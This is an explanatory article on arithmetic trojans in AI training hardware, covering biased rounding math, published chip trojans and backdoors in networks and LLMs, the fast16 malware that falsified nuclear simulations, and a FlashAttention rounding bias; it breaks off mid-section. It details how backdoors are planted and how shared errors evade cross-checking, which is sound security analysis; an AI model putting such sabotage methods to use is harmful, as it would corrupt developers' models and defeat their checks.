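# Arithmetic Trojans in AI Training Hardware: Biased Rounding, Accumulation and Gradients

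## What an arithmetic trojan could change during training

An arithmetic trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to the circuits that multiply, add or round numbers on a chip. Engineers call these circuits the datapath, to distinguish them from the memory that holds numbers and the control logic that schedules the work. The subject overlaps with hardware security, which studies how attackers tamper with chips, and numerical analysis, which studies the errors in computer arithmetic. Untampered chips also make rounding errors, so the errors a trojan adds could go unnoticed among them.

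A change to a chip's arithmetic can have unusually wide effects in neural network training, because training repeats the same few operations an enormous number of times, often on thousands of identical chips, and in number formats so coarse that a single rounding can be off by several percent. An attacker who controlled the datapath could try to degrade the model slowly, so that the developer pays for a long run and gets a worse network than the data and computing power should have produced. A more ambitious attacker could try to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Tampering is harder to recognize because runs also go wrong without an attacker, for example in the familiar sudden rises in error called loss spikes.

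As of early December 2026, nobody has published a hardware trojan that targets the arithmetic of training. Nobody has publicly reported one in a working AI chip either, but that is weaker evidence, because few people are in a position to look. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, doubt that anyone can fully check a chip with billions of transistors against its design. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, describes more familiar hardware problems for security teams: exploits of graphics-chip memory, firmware bypasses and counterfeit parts.

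### Trojans that researchers have built

A hardware trojan has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, its effect on the circuit. In an early attack, described in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) altered on average 0.03% of the neurons in one layer of a small image classifier. This made the classifier assign a chosen input to a chosen class without changing its predictions on test data. A trojan can enter through the factory, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks or the design company itself. Makers test finished chips, but a trojan that rarely triggers can pass those tests, as Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*. Their survey, like most of the research, covers attacks on inference, meaning the use of a trained network.

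*Evil from Within* best shows how little circuitry an attack needs. Warnecke and colleagues put a trojan into a commercial accelerator design, the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, and targeted a network that recognizes traffic signs. An accelerator is too small to hold a whole network, so the parameters stream through it in pieces. The trojan compares the incoming data with a short stored list and, on a match, swaps in other values. Swapping 30 parameters, 0.069% of the total, made the network read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain pattern covered 6.25% of the image. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down. The parameters changed only inside the chip, so a cryptographic check of the network's file would not detect the attack.

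That trojan changes the inputs to the arithmetic but leaves the arithmetic itself alone. Others act closer to the datapath. *Hu-Fu* (2018) puts the payload in the adding part of the processing unit, where extra selectors replace some products with zero before the sum, again adding almost no circuitry. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, September 2026) demonstrates a trojan that counts inferences and, after a set number, adds a constant to the score of one class. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 92.96% to 10.12%, about what guessing would give. The design tool's own checks missed the trojan because they run a single input and then reset the circuit.

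Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, swap the wires that feed an adder, without adding any circuitry. Since A + B equals B + A, the sums are correct at first, but the swap stresses the transistors unevenly, so some wear out early and the adder becomes too slow for the chip's clock. In their experiments, inference accuracy fell by up to 64% over four years of use. The average loss was 51% for image networks and 14% for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The grid-shaped multiplying units they attacked are also used for training, for example in Google's TPU chips, but they measured only inference.

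Some of this literature now focuses on slow damage. IEEE's *Hidden Weaknesses* describes six "accuracy-degrading" trojans, tested on the small image network LeNet-5, that make a model drift, whereas earlier attacks made it fail abruptly. Language models are now targets too. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (November 2026), Amgain, Paria and colleagues split a backdoor between edited weights and a tampered accelerator, so that the edited model behaves normally on trusted hardware. The attack succeeded up to 99.5% of the time when the trigger was in the prompt. This paper also concerns inference.

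### Why an error in training lasts

An arithmetic trojan that acts during training can change a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. These errors are saved with the model and remain in every copy, even when the copy runs on untampered chips. A trojan that acts only at inference leaves the weights unchanged, so the harm stops when the owner moves the network to an untampered chip. An attacker who targets training therefore needs tampered chips only in the cluster that produces the model, rather than wherever it runs.

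In *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*, Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) found that brief memory faults during training could leave a permanent backdoor in a network. They modeled rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory through repeated access to neighboring rows. Although these are not arithmetic faults, the paper describes two obstacles that an arithmetic trojan would face just as much. A network's internal values change at every step, so the attacker cannot know in advance which numbers will pass through the circuit. Later training steps can also repair damage done by earlier ones.

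The second obstacle matters a great deal. One wrong number in one step pushes the model slightly in a random direction, and the next thousand steps mostly undo it. But an error that pushes the same way every time can accumulate. Whether a trojan could produce such an error depends on where it sits in the hardware.

### One training step, circuit by circuit

Training lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, in many small steps. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which every chip runs its own batch of examples through the network, layer by layer. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. To produce one output number, the chip multiplies perhaps a few thousand inputs, each by its own weight, and adds the products into an accumulator, the register that holds the running sum. The multipliers take in low-precision numbers, the accumulator usually keeps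 more digits, and the chip rounds the finished sum back to a low-precision format before passing it on.

If all chips add the same small constant to some output of the forward pass on every training step, training fits the weights to the network as those chips compute it and can absorb much of the constant. The damage would show later, when the developer runs the model on chips that do not add the constant.

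The backward pass starts from the loss and computes the gradient, a list of numbers for how each weight should change to lower the loss. Each layer needs two more matrix multiplications in this pass, one to carry the error signal to the layer below and one to compute the gradient for the layer's own weights. The chip multiplies, sums and rounds as it does in the forward pass. But an arithmetic error confined to the backward pass doesn't affect how the loss is measured, so the developer would see only that the model learned less than it should have.

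The chips then average their gradients so they all apply the same update. This stage consists almost entirely of additions, each followed by rounding. An error here affects the update more than an error of the same relative size in one chip's own gradient, because it shifts the total that every chip receives.

In the last step, the optimizer turns the averaged gradient into new weights. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer for large models, also keeps running averages, takes square roots and divides. Developers commonly keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights for this step because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit weight. The chip then makes a rounded, low-precision copy for the next forward pass.

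### Number formats and rounding

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that gives its digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give smaller gaps between representable numbers. Training now relies heavily on low-precision formats (16 bits or fewer) because they save memory and let a chip do more multiplications per second.

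| Format | Sign / exponent / fraction bits | Gap just above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, for comparison | 1 / 8 / 23 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 0.125 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 / 5 / 2 | 0.25 | 57,344 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 / 2 / 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

FP4 has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It is usable because software stores a scale factor with each small block of numbers.

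The gap between two neighboring numbers in a format has the name ulp, for "unit in the last place". It grows with the number: in BF16 it is 0.0078 between 1 and 2 and twice that between 2 and 4. When an exact result falls into a gap, the chip has to pick a neighbor. Round-to-nearest takes the closer one, so the error never exceeds half an ulp, and over many varied inputs the errors up and down nearly cancel. Truncation simply drops the extra bits and always moves toward zero. Its error can reach almost a full ulp and averages half an ulp, in one direction. (Stochastic rounding, which picks a neighbor at random with suitable odds, is a third option.)

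Truncation's worst-case error is only twice that of round-to-nearest, but the gap grows over many operations. Over a thousand additions of positive numbers, with the ulp held fixed for simplicity, truncation loses half an ulp per addition on average, or about 500 ulps in all. Under round-to-nearest, each error has a typical size of 0.29 ulp and a random sign, so the total error is typically about 9 ulps. The whole difference comes from rounding bias, which is an average error other than zero.

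Suppose a weight of 1.5, stored in BF16 with no master copy, receives alternating updates of +0.001 and −0.001. Exact arithmetic would return it to 1.5 after every pair, and so would round-to-nearest, because both updates are too small to change the stored value. Under truncation, the upward update is lost, but the downward one gives 1.499, which the chip cuts to the next BF16 value below, 1.4922. After 64 pairs, the weight has fallen from 1.5 to 1.0, although the updates sum to zero.

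### Why bias matters more than size

The same reasoning applies to a whole run. Consider one number in the gradient, and suppose that the computed value differs from the true one by a constant b plus random noise of typical size s. The noise includes the large natural variation that comes from the choice of examples in each batch. Over T steps the constant parts add up to Tb. The random parts partly cancel: if they are independent of each other, their variances add, the total variance is Ts², and the typical size of the sum is s√T. The bias catches up with the noise when

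Tb = s√T, which gives T = (s/b)².

If the bias is a thousandth of the noise (b/s = 0.001), one chip working alone needs a million steps to reach that point, and the bias is invisible in any single step. This ratio is an illustration; nobody has measured it for a trojan.

Large runs average over many chips, so it matters whether the chips make the same errors. An independent error occurs on one chip or at one moment, so other chips or a second try give the right answer. The usual example is silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns wrong results without any error signal. A shared error occurs on every chip of the same design when given the same input. A design flaw, whether accidental or planted, naturally produces shared errors.

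With N chips, averaging shrinks the noise to s/√N. It does nothing to a shared bias, because the average of N equal numbers is that number. The crossing point moves to

T = (s/b)²/N,

and for a thousand chips with b/s = 0.001 that means 1,000 steps, a small part of a large training run. If only one chip has the bias, averaging divides b by N as well, and the bias overtakes the noise only after

T = N(s/b)²,

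which is a billion steps, far more than any training run takes. The two cases differ by a factor of N², here a million. A bigger cluster protects the developer against a single bad chip and makes a shared bias more effective, because it averages away the noise that would otherwise drown it.

An attacker with access to the design could still choose independent errors. The trojan in *Evil from Within* waits for instructions after delivery, and Warnecke and colleagues note that someone could build it into every vehicle and activate it only in selected ones. Independent errors would sacrifice the attacker's main advantage in slowly biasing training, but they would avoid leaving the same error pattern on every chip.

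A developer also cannot expose a shared error just by repeating the calculation on another make of chip and looking for any difference, because untampered chips of different designs already disagree slightly. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with models shaped to give different predictions for the same input on different common graphics chips, none of which had been tampered with.

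The sum Tb assumes that the bias keeps its direction in the space of weights. Truncation always moves toward zero, so it lowers positive numbers and raises negative ones. If a gradient entry changes sign from step to step, the bias changes sign with it. Always rounding down avoids this sign change. But a circuit with a constant rounding rule can still produce a bias that changes direction, because the numbers passing through it change as the network learns.

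### How the loss pushes back

In real training, a weight does not drift without limit the way Tb grows, because moving away from its best value raises the loss, and the gradient then pushes the weight back.

The simplest model is a loss with a single weight w and a curvature h, L(w) = hw²/2, whose minimum lies at zero. The true gradient is hw. With a constant bias the chip computes hw + b, and the updates stop on average when this equals zero, at w = −b/h. The bias has moved the resting point by b/h. Put that into the loss and the cost comes out as

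h(b/h)²/2 = b²/(2h).

With a gradient bias of b = 0.001 and a curvature of h = 1, the weight moves by 0.001 and the loss rises by 0.0000005, which nobody would notice. With a curvature of 0.01, the weight moves by 0.1 and the loss rises a hundred times as much. The harm is therefore concentrated in flat directions, where the loss hardly changes with the weight and so does little to counter the bias. The increase in each direction is small, but the increases add up, and a large model has billions of weights.

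If the weight starts at its minimum and the learning rate is η, the average displacement after t steps is −(b/h)(1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ). For small t this is close to −ηbt, the linear growth given by the earlier sum. After roughly 1/(ηh) steps, growth slows and the displacement settles at −b/h. The linear approximation therefore holds until the loss gradient offsets much of the bias, which in a flat direction can take most of the run.

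The restoring push from the loss also confines the noise. On one chip, the weight jitters around its resting point with a typical size of about s√(η/2h). With N chips and a shared bias, the shift b/h exceeds the jitter if 1/(ηh), roughly the number of steps the loss takes to correct a displacement, is larger than (s/b)²/(2N). That threshold is 500 steps for the thousand-chip example, or 500 million if only one of those chips has the bias. These thresholds are half the earlier crossing points, but they now describe how flat the loss must be in a given direction for the bias to exceed the noise.

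### What theory proves about biased gradients

A quadratic with one weight is a toy. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, treat a much wider class of losses. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the plain method with random batches.) They split the bias into a part that scales with the true gradient and a part that does not:

‖bias‖² ≤ m‖gradient‖² + ζ², with m between 0 and 1.

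If ζ is zero and m is below 1, training still reaches the exact solution but takes longer. If ζ is not zero, training in general reaches only a neighborhood of the solution. When m = 0 and the loss rises steeply enough away from its minimum, as measured by a constant μ that plays the role of curvature, the remaining excess loss is at most ζ²/(2μ) plus a noise term. The first term matches the earlier b²/(2h), and no choice of learning rate removes it, though a lower learning rate does shrink the noise term.

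Their split helps show which trojans could work. Truncating a finished gradient in BF16 removes less than 1/128 of each entry. That error scales with the gradient, m is below 0.0001, and training slows only slightly. To do lasting harm, an error has to persist as the true gradient shrinks toward zero. Such an error is more likely to arise in the long sums inside a matrix multiplication. When large positive and negative products nearly cancel, the rounding error scales with the products rather than with their small sum, so the sum can go to zero while the error remains.

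The guarantees are weaker for the losses of real networks, which have many valleys and flat stretches. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) gives a general bound, with three terms, on how small the gradient becomes at the best point of the run. With a suitably chosen learning rate, more steps reduce one term and a smaller learning rate reduces another, but the third reflects the constant part of the bias and stays. Even a small gradient does not ensure a good model. Ajalloeian and Stich construct a loss that grows in a straight line far from its minimum, so that its slope is never more than 1, and subtract 2 from every gradient. From any starting point beyond 1, the computed gradient is −1 and the weight moves away forever, at any learning rate. No careful attacker would choose a bias twice as large as the steepest slope of the loss, but the example shows that the b/h result depends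 on a gradient that grows with distance from the minimum.

### What Adam changes

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent gradients (not the m in the bound above), and v, the average of their squares. It moves the weight by −η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam's "bias-correction" terms don't help against a trojan, because they correct for both averages starting at zero and fade after the early steps. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) first proves its result without these terms and with ε set to zero, then adds both back with small changes to the proof.

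Adam's division by √v makes some errors harmless. If a trojan halved every gradient, m and √v would both halve, and the weights would move almost exactly as before. A constant bias does not cancel in this way. In a direction where noise dominates, √v is about as large as the noise, so the drift per step is ηb/s on one chip. Averaging over a thousand chips that share the bias cuts the noise by a factor of about 32, and with b/s = 0.001 the drift rises to about 3% of η per step. In a direction with hardly any noise or true gradient, the bias determines √v, and Adam takes steps of nearly the full size η in the direction of the bias, as long as the bias is well above ε. Weights that rarely receive a gradient, such as those for rare words, would be the most exposed. Adam mainly changes how fast each weight reaches its resting point. The resting point stays near b/h, provided that v changes slowly,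 because the average step is zero only where the average computed gradient is zero.

Proofs for this family of optimizers support the same conclusion. Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, cover Adagrad and RMSProp, which are related to Adam and also divide by the root of past squared gradients, but they do not cover Adam itself. Their bound on the gradient remaining after n steps has a part that shrinks like log n/√n and a part set by the bias. They also ran Adagrad on a ten-dimensional least-squares problem with artificial bias added. A constant bias had an effect that never vanished. When the bias shrank in proportion to n^(−1/4), Adagrad converged as fast as it did without bias.

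Adam also gives a trojan a target that plain gradient descent lacks, the stored average v. With a typical setting, each step keeps 99.9% of the old v and adds 0.1% of the newest squared gradient, and a change that small is usually less than the ulp of a BF16 number. Truncation would then discard small increases and turn small decreases into drops of a whole ulp, much as with the weight of 1.5 above. As v shrinks, Adam's steps grow. *A Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Optimizers under Floating-point Quantization* (2025) reports a related effect in arithmetic without a trojan, where rounding errors hurt Adam significantly more as the share of the old v kept at each step approaches 100%. Muon, a newer optimizer that works on whole weight matrices, was more robust than Adam in the paper's language-model tests.

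The same paper proves that Muon converges even if rounding errors don't average to zero, provided their relative size shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. The number of fraction bits must therefore grow with the logarithm of T. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about ten fraction bits. FP16 has ten and BF16 has seven, so the guarantee may not cover a long BF16 run even on an untampered chip.

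## fast16: malware that falsified physics simulations

In 2005 an unknown developer, almost certainly working for a state, built fast16, Windows malware that falsified the results of physics simulations. It is the only documented case of state-grade sabotage aimed at numerical results. It rewrote a simulation program's instructions in memory, and the processor carried out the altered instructions correctly, so it was not a hardware trojan. But its developer had to decide how wrong to make the numbers and how to keep a second computer from giving the right ones, as the designer of an arithmetic trojan would.

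The name fast16 became public in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One leaked file listed software that NSA operators might find on computers they had broken into, and its entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS published the first public analysis, *fast16*, in April 2026. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found a sample in 2019 but could not work out its purpose until years later, when he and Vitaly Kamluk used AI to decipher it. In May, the security firm Symantec identified the target as simulations of nuclear explosions.

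Nobody has claimed responsibility for fast16. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes a US origin as probable. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran's weapons program as the target, though he could not rule out North Korea or Syria. Alongside Symantec's report, the Institute published its own analysis of the weapons-testing phases that fast16 targeted.

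### How it found and patched its targets

One part of fast16 installed and spread the malware. The other was a driver, which ran with the operating system's privileges. The driver loaded when the computer started and placed itself between Windows and the disk, so every file passed through it on the way to memory. Once the desktop appeared, it began looking for programs that contained a marker left by Intel's compiler.

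The driver compared each such program with 101 rules. Each rule paired a short pattern of machine code with a change to make wherever the pattern appeared. Some patterns contained wildcards, so one rule could match several variants of the same code, and some rules applied only after an earlier one had matched. The driver changed the code as it was read from disk into memory, so the program's file on disk stayed the same.

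Most of the rules redirected the program's flow, as malware often does. SentinelLABS found one inserted block that instead used a long sequence of floating-point instructions to scale the values in three of the program's internal arrays. To identify the intended targets, the researchers ran the rules' patterns against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The best candidates were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a structural engineering program; and MOHID, a water-modeling program.

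Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and identified a second, a similar program called AUTODYN. The 101 rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of one of the two programs. The developers must have had copies of those builds, or very good information about them, because a pattern of machine code can stop matching when the vendor recompiles the program.

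### When it acted

Both programs have many harmless uses, and fast16 did not tamper with those. Symantec describes three tampering mechanisms. Two of them first checked the user's chosen equation of state, the formula that relates a material's pressure to its density, and continued only if it was one of three that suit simulations of high explosives. They then waited until a certain quantity in the simulation had risen to five times its initial value, which kept them inactive during setup and small trial runs.

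The last condition was density, and the malware began tampering when the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec it can reach 30 only under the shock compression of an implosion device, in which explosives squeeze a uranium core. An engineer who tested the infected program on a car crash, or even on an ordinary explosion, would have got correct results.

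Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) explained much of this logic in April, before anyone had confirmed the target. It describes a 1,104-byte routine with a separate 170-byte table of settings. One part followed the simulation's progress and contained the same factor of five, while another recorded the highest value so far of some physical quantity. When both had reached the right stage, the routine calculated its distortion once and kept it fixed for the rest of the run. Reversemode could not identify the quantity, but the settings included the numbers 19, 48 and 60. The first is close to uranium's normal density, and the other two match densities that Symantec later found in the tampering rules.

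### How wrong it made the numbers

The mechanism Symantec calls Mechanism A was crude. It did nothing the first and sixteenth times the program reached the patched code. On other passes, once the input value was between 30 and 65, it cut the outputs to 10% of their true values and kept them there.

Mechanisms B (for LS-DYNA) and C (for AUTODYN) reduced the values gradually. Mechanism B changed the stresses in the material, which here amount to its pressure. It left them alone up to a density of 30 and then lowered them along a straight line that would reach 1% of the true value at a density of 60. For a density ρ between 30 and 60, the program therefore got the true stress multiplied by

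1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30)/30.

The number 60 only set the slope, so the simulation did not have to reach it. Mechanism C worked the same way, with four slopes for different versions of the software. The last two columns of the table follow from Symantec's figures.

| Mechanism | End density (g/cm³) | Share of true value left there | Reduction at 31 g/cm³ | Reduction at 33 g/cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60 | 1% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
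| C | 60 | 42% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| C | 40 | 10% | 9.0% | 27% |
| C | 47 | 10% | 5.3% | 16% |
| C | 48 | 8% | 5.1% | 15% |

Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found the graphs unusual if the malware lowered the correct values by 1 to 5 percent. By that standard, the sabotage stays inconspicuous up to a density of about 32.6 with the gentlest slope and about 30.6 with the steepest. How noticeable it was therefore depended on how far the simulated core was compressed and which version of the software the engineers were running. Mechanism A was always conspicuous by this standard.

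### Why it spread, and what the engineers may have noticed

fast16 could defeat the obvious defense against a falsified calculation, which is to repeat it on another computer. It copied itself to other Windows machines on the same network, using ordinary file sharing and weak administrator passwords, and installed the driver there too. A colleague who reran the simulation on one of those machines would have got the same wrong answer, which in the terms used for AI chips is a shared error rather than an independent one.

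fast16 also checked that a new machine's address belonged to the local network before spreading to it, and did not spread if it found any of 18 security products. Both precautions lowered the risk that an outsider would discover it, but a clean computer elsewhere, or one running any of those products, could still have produced the right result.

The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong. Symantec points out that if the developers added the groups of rules as they needed them, they wrote a group for an older version of the software after one for a newer version. The engineers may have blamed the software and gone back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted too. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, and there are other explanations. For example, the attackers might have learned late that one team had never upgraded. Either way, the attackers seem to have kept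 receiving intelligence about which versions their targets used.

### Did it corrupt the calculation or only the display?

According to Zero Day, which interviewed Symantec's researchers and Albright, fast16 replaced the real values on the engineers' graphs with false ones, so a successful simulated test looked like a failure. The engineers would have seen too little pressure and concluded that the core had not reached supercriticality, the state in which a nuclear chain reaction grows explosively. They might then have added explosives or changed their equations to fix a problem that did not exist. Albright thinks this wasted time and hurt morale, and he highly doubts that the false numbers were ever used in a real device.

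The code suggests that the malware altered the simulation itself, not only its graphs. Reversemode found that the routine returned its altered values to the solver, the part of the program that computes the physics. In such simulations, the pressure at one moment determines how the material moves in the next, so a false pressure would distort everything that follows. This is consistent with Symantec's test, in which researchers ran a tampered simulation up to 33 g/cm³ and the material was compressed more than it should have been, presumably because the falsified pressure no longer resisted compression properly. Changing only the graphs could not have had that effect.

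This makes it harder to say what the engineers would have concluded. Low pressure suggests a failed design, but high density suggests a successful one, because compression makes the core supercritical. Symantec leaves open whether the tampered runs showed false failures, false successes or plain anomalies, and notes that an expert might have spotted the inconsistencies. SentinelLABS, writing before the target was known, thought the errors might even contribute to catastrophic physical damage. There is good evidence that fast16 corrupted the calculation, but its intended effect on the engineers is still a matter of interpretation.

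The researchers also disagree about when fast16 appeared relative to Stuxnet, the US-Israeli malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. SentinelLABS writes that fast16 came at least five years earlier, which is about right if one counts to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) puts it two years before the earliest known version of Stuxnet. Zero Day considers the two contemporary. The main fast16 program is dated August 30, 2005, and by November of that year someone had registered the internet domains that would later control Stuxnet. These accounts are compatible, and differ mostly in which event they count as Stuxnet's beginning. It is unknown when fast16 first infected a target.

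### What carries over to AI training

fast16 shows that a state was willing to spend great effort on making a rival's calculations wrong, where it could have stolen the results or destroyed the computers. It also shows how sabotage can pass for a software problem. Developers of large AI models deal with bugs and unstable runs all the time, so they would have even more innocent explanations to choose from. And if they did go back to an older version of their software, as the engineers may have done, that would not remove a trojan in the chip's circuits.

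The attackers' method of choosing when to act is much harder to transfer to AI hardware. fast16 could look up which equation the user had selected, and a density of 30 g/cm³ means the same thing in every simulation of uranium. A multiplier in an AI chip receives unlabeled numbers, so a value of 30 might belong to a gradient, a weight or some intermediate result. To recognize a particular stage of training, a trojan in the datapath would need some connection to the chip's control logic or a pattern in the numbers themselves. Its makers also could not easily revise it, whereas the developers of fast16 wrote new rules when their targets changed software.

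An expert can also notice when the pressure in a physics simulation is wrong, because the laws of physics and the properties of uranium determine what it should be at a given density. Nobody knows in advance which weights a training run should produce, so the developer has less to check the result against. But an attacker who biased the rounding in a training run also could not calculate the finished model's behavior in the way the makers of fast16 could calculate what a lower pressure would do to a simulated implosion.

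In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that sees a rival close to dominance in AI would sabotage the rival's project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the threat could deter states from racing for superintelligence. An attack like fast16 could slow a rival down, but it would not deter a rival that blamed its own software and did not know it had been attacked.

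Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), replied that such deterrence requires states to see how far their rivals have come, and that this is harder than its proponents allow. The history of fast16 gives some support to both sides. Its makers apparently had enough access to know which version of a simulation program a secret weapons team was using. Yet intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Iran had a weapons program at that time. A US assessment in 2007 held that Iran had halted its program in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies insisted that it had resumed in 2005.

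## A rounding bias in FlashAttention that made GPT-2 training collapse

Rounding on an untampered chip can still push a network steadily in one direction. For more than two years, people training small versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, reported that the loss suddenly exploded after several thousand steps. This happened when they combined the BF16 format with FlashAttention, a fast way of computing part of the network. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced the explosion to a rounding bias. The chips were working correctly and rounding to nearest, yet the errors had a constant sign and moved the network's parameters in nearly the same direction at every step.

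### The failing run

Qiu and Yao trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They used four Nvidia A100 GPUs and the AdamW optimizer, a common variant of Adam. Each step covered about 524,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The forward pass ran in BF16 and the backward pass in FP32.

A training program normally shuffles its data, so two runs differ even with identical arithmetic. Qiu and Yao recorded the batch order from a failed run and reused it in every later experiment. If a change to the arithmetic then prevented the explosion, different data could not be the reason.

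Users already knew that they could prevent the failure by using FP32 or the standard attention method, which made training slower, but nobody had explained why this worked. The failure also didn't occur in every run. Qiu and Yao cite an experiment by Joonhyung Lee and colleagues in which roughly 10% of GPT-2 runs diverged in pure BF16, while none did in TF32, which has three more fraction bits.

### Attention and the shortcut in FlashAttention

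Attention lets a network combine information from different tokens in a text. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. The output for a token is an average of all the values v, in which higher scores s count for more:

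o = Σ exp(sⱼ − m) vⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ − m).

Here m is the largest score in the row. Subtracting it prevents the exponentials from overflowing and makes no difference in exact arithmetic, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. The token with the largest score therefore has a raw attention weight of exp(0), which is exactly 1, and if two tokens tie for the largest score, both have this weight.

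A text of N tokens has N² scores, which take up a lot of memory. FlashAttention works through them in blocks and never stores them all. Its backward pass recomputes the attention weights and also needs one extra number for each token, δ. The direct way to get δ is from the attention weights. FlashAttention instead takes the output O that it saved in the forward pass, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the output's gradient dO, and adds up the products for each token:

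δ = rowsum(dO ∘ O).

The two methods give the same δ in exact arithmetic, but on a chip, the more efficient one carries any rounding error in the saved output into the gradient.

### How Qiu and Yao isolated the cause

Qiu and Yao first made FlashAttention process the whole text as a single block. Training still failed, so the division into blocks was not the cause. They then measured the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and found an abnormal rise in the attention part of layer 2. Training also failed when only layer 2 used FlashAttention, but switching layer 2 alone to standard attention prevented the failure.

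Within that layer, they replaced one calculation at a time with a more exact version. Training became stable when they computed δ from the attention weights, and also when they kept the shortcut but computed the output in FP32. Each layer runs 12 copies of attention, called heads, in parallel, and computing the output in FP32 for six of them was enough. Only one product needed FP32, the raw attention weights times the values, which is the numerator of the fraction above.

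All these tests assume that the chip's FP32 results are correct. That was reasonable here, but it would not be if a trojan also affected FP32 arithmetic.

### Why round-to-nearest became biased

To compute that product, the chip multiplies each raw weight by its value, adds the results in FP32 and rounds the sum to BF16. Qiu and Yao found large errors where several raw weights in a row were exactly 1 and the matching values were mostly negative.

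A weight of exactly 1 leaves the value unchanged, so the product still has BF16's seven fraction bits. When the chip adds two such products of similar size, the sum overflows the significand (the digits of a floating-point number, including the leading 1). The chip then shifts the digits one place to the right, which leaves one bit too many for BF16. The chip can drop that bit without loss if it is 0, but if it is 1, the sum lies exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers.

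Round-to-nearest resolves such ties by rounding to the neighbor whose last bit is 0, which over many sums rounds up about as often as down. But the other tokens in the row also have small raw weights, and since most of their values are negative, they usually make the sum slightly more negative. The sum is then no longer a tie, and the chip always rounds it away from zero. Su (2025), in *Low-Precision Attention May Suffer from Biased Rounding Errors*, describes the pattern as two large numbers and a small one. He had run into similar problems while training the language model Kimi K2.

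In Qiu and Yao's worked example, the exact sum is −4.70399. The nearest BF16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, and the halfway point is −4.703125. The sum is less than 0.001 past that point, so the chip rounds it to −4.71875, an error of −0.01476. If the sum had been exactly halfway, the tie rule would have rounded it to −4.6875, an error of +0.0156.

The table extends this example to four consecutive sums of two large products. It compares how each sum rounds on its own with how it rounds after small negative terms are added.

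| Sum of the two large products | Rounded alone | Error | Rounded with small terms | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6875 | −4.6875 | 0 | −4.6875 | 0 |
| −4.703125 | −4.6875 | +0.0156 | −4.71875 | −0.0156 |
| −4.71875 | −4.71875 | 0 | −4.71875 | 0 |
| −4.734375 | −4.75 | −0.0156 | −4.75 | −0.0156 |
| Average | | 0 | | −0.0078 |

If all four cases are equally common, the average error with the small terms is a quarter of an ulp, away from zero. Truncating the same four sums would give an average error of the same size toward zero, so under these conditions rounding to nearest is as biased as dropping the extra bits.

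A more precise accumulator does not prevent this. The FP32 accumulator contributes to the bias because it preserves the small terms that break the ties. Su points out that the bias is weaker when more large products enter the sum, because the chip then drops more bits and exact ties are rarer. The bias also largely disappears when the raw weights are irregular fractions below 1. Their products with the values have many digits, so the part that the chip discards varies and the errors roughly cancel.

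### From the rounding error to the network's parameters

The bias made some entries of the output too negative. In two of the most affected entries, the output's gradient was also negative, so the product of the error and the gradient was positive, which made the computed δ too large. εₜ denotes this excess for token t.

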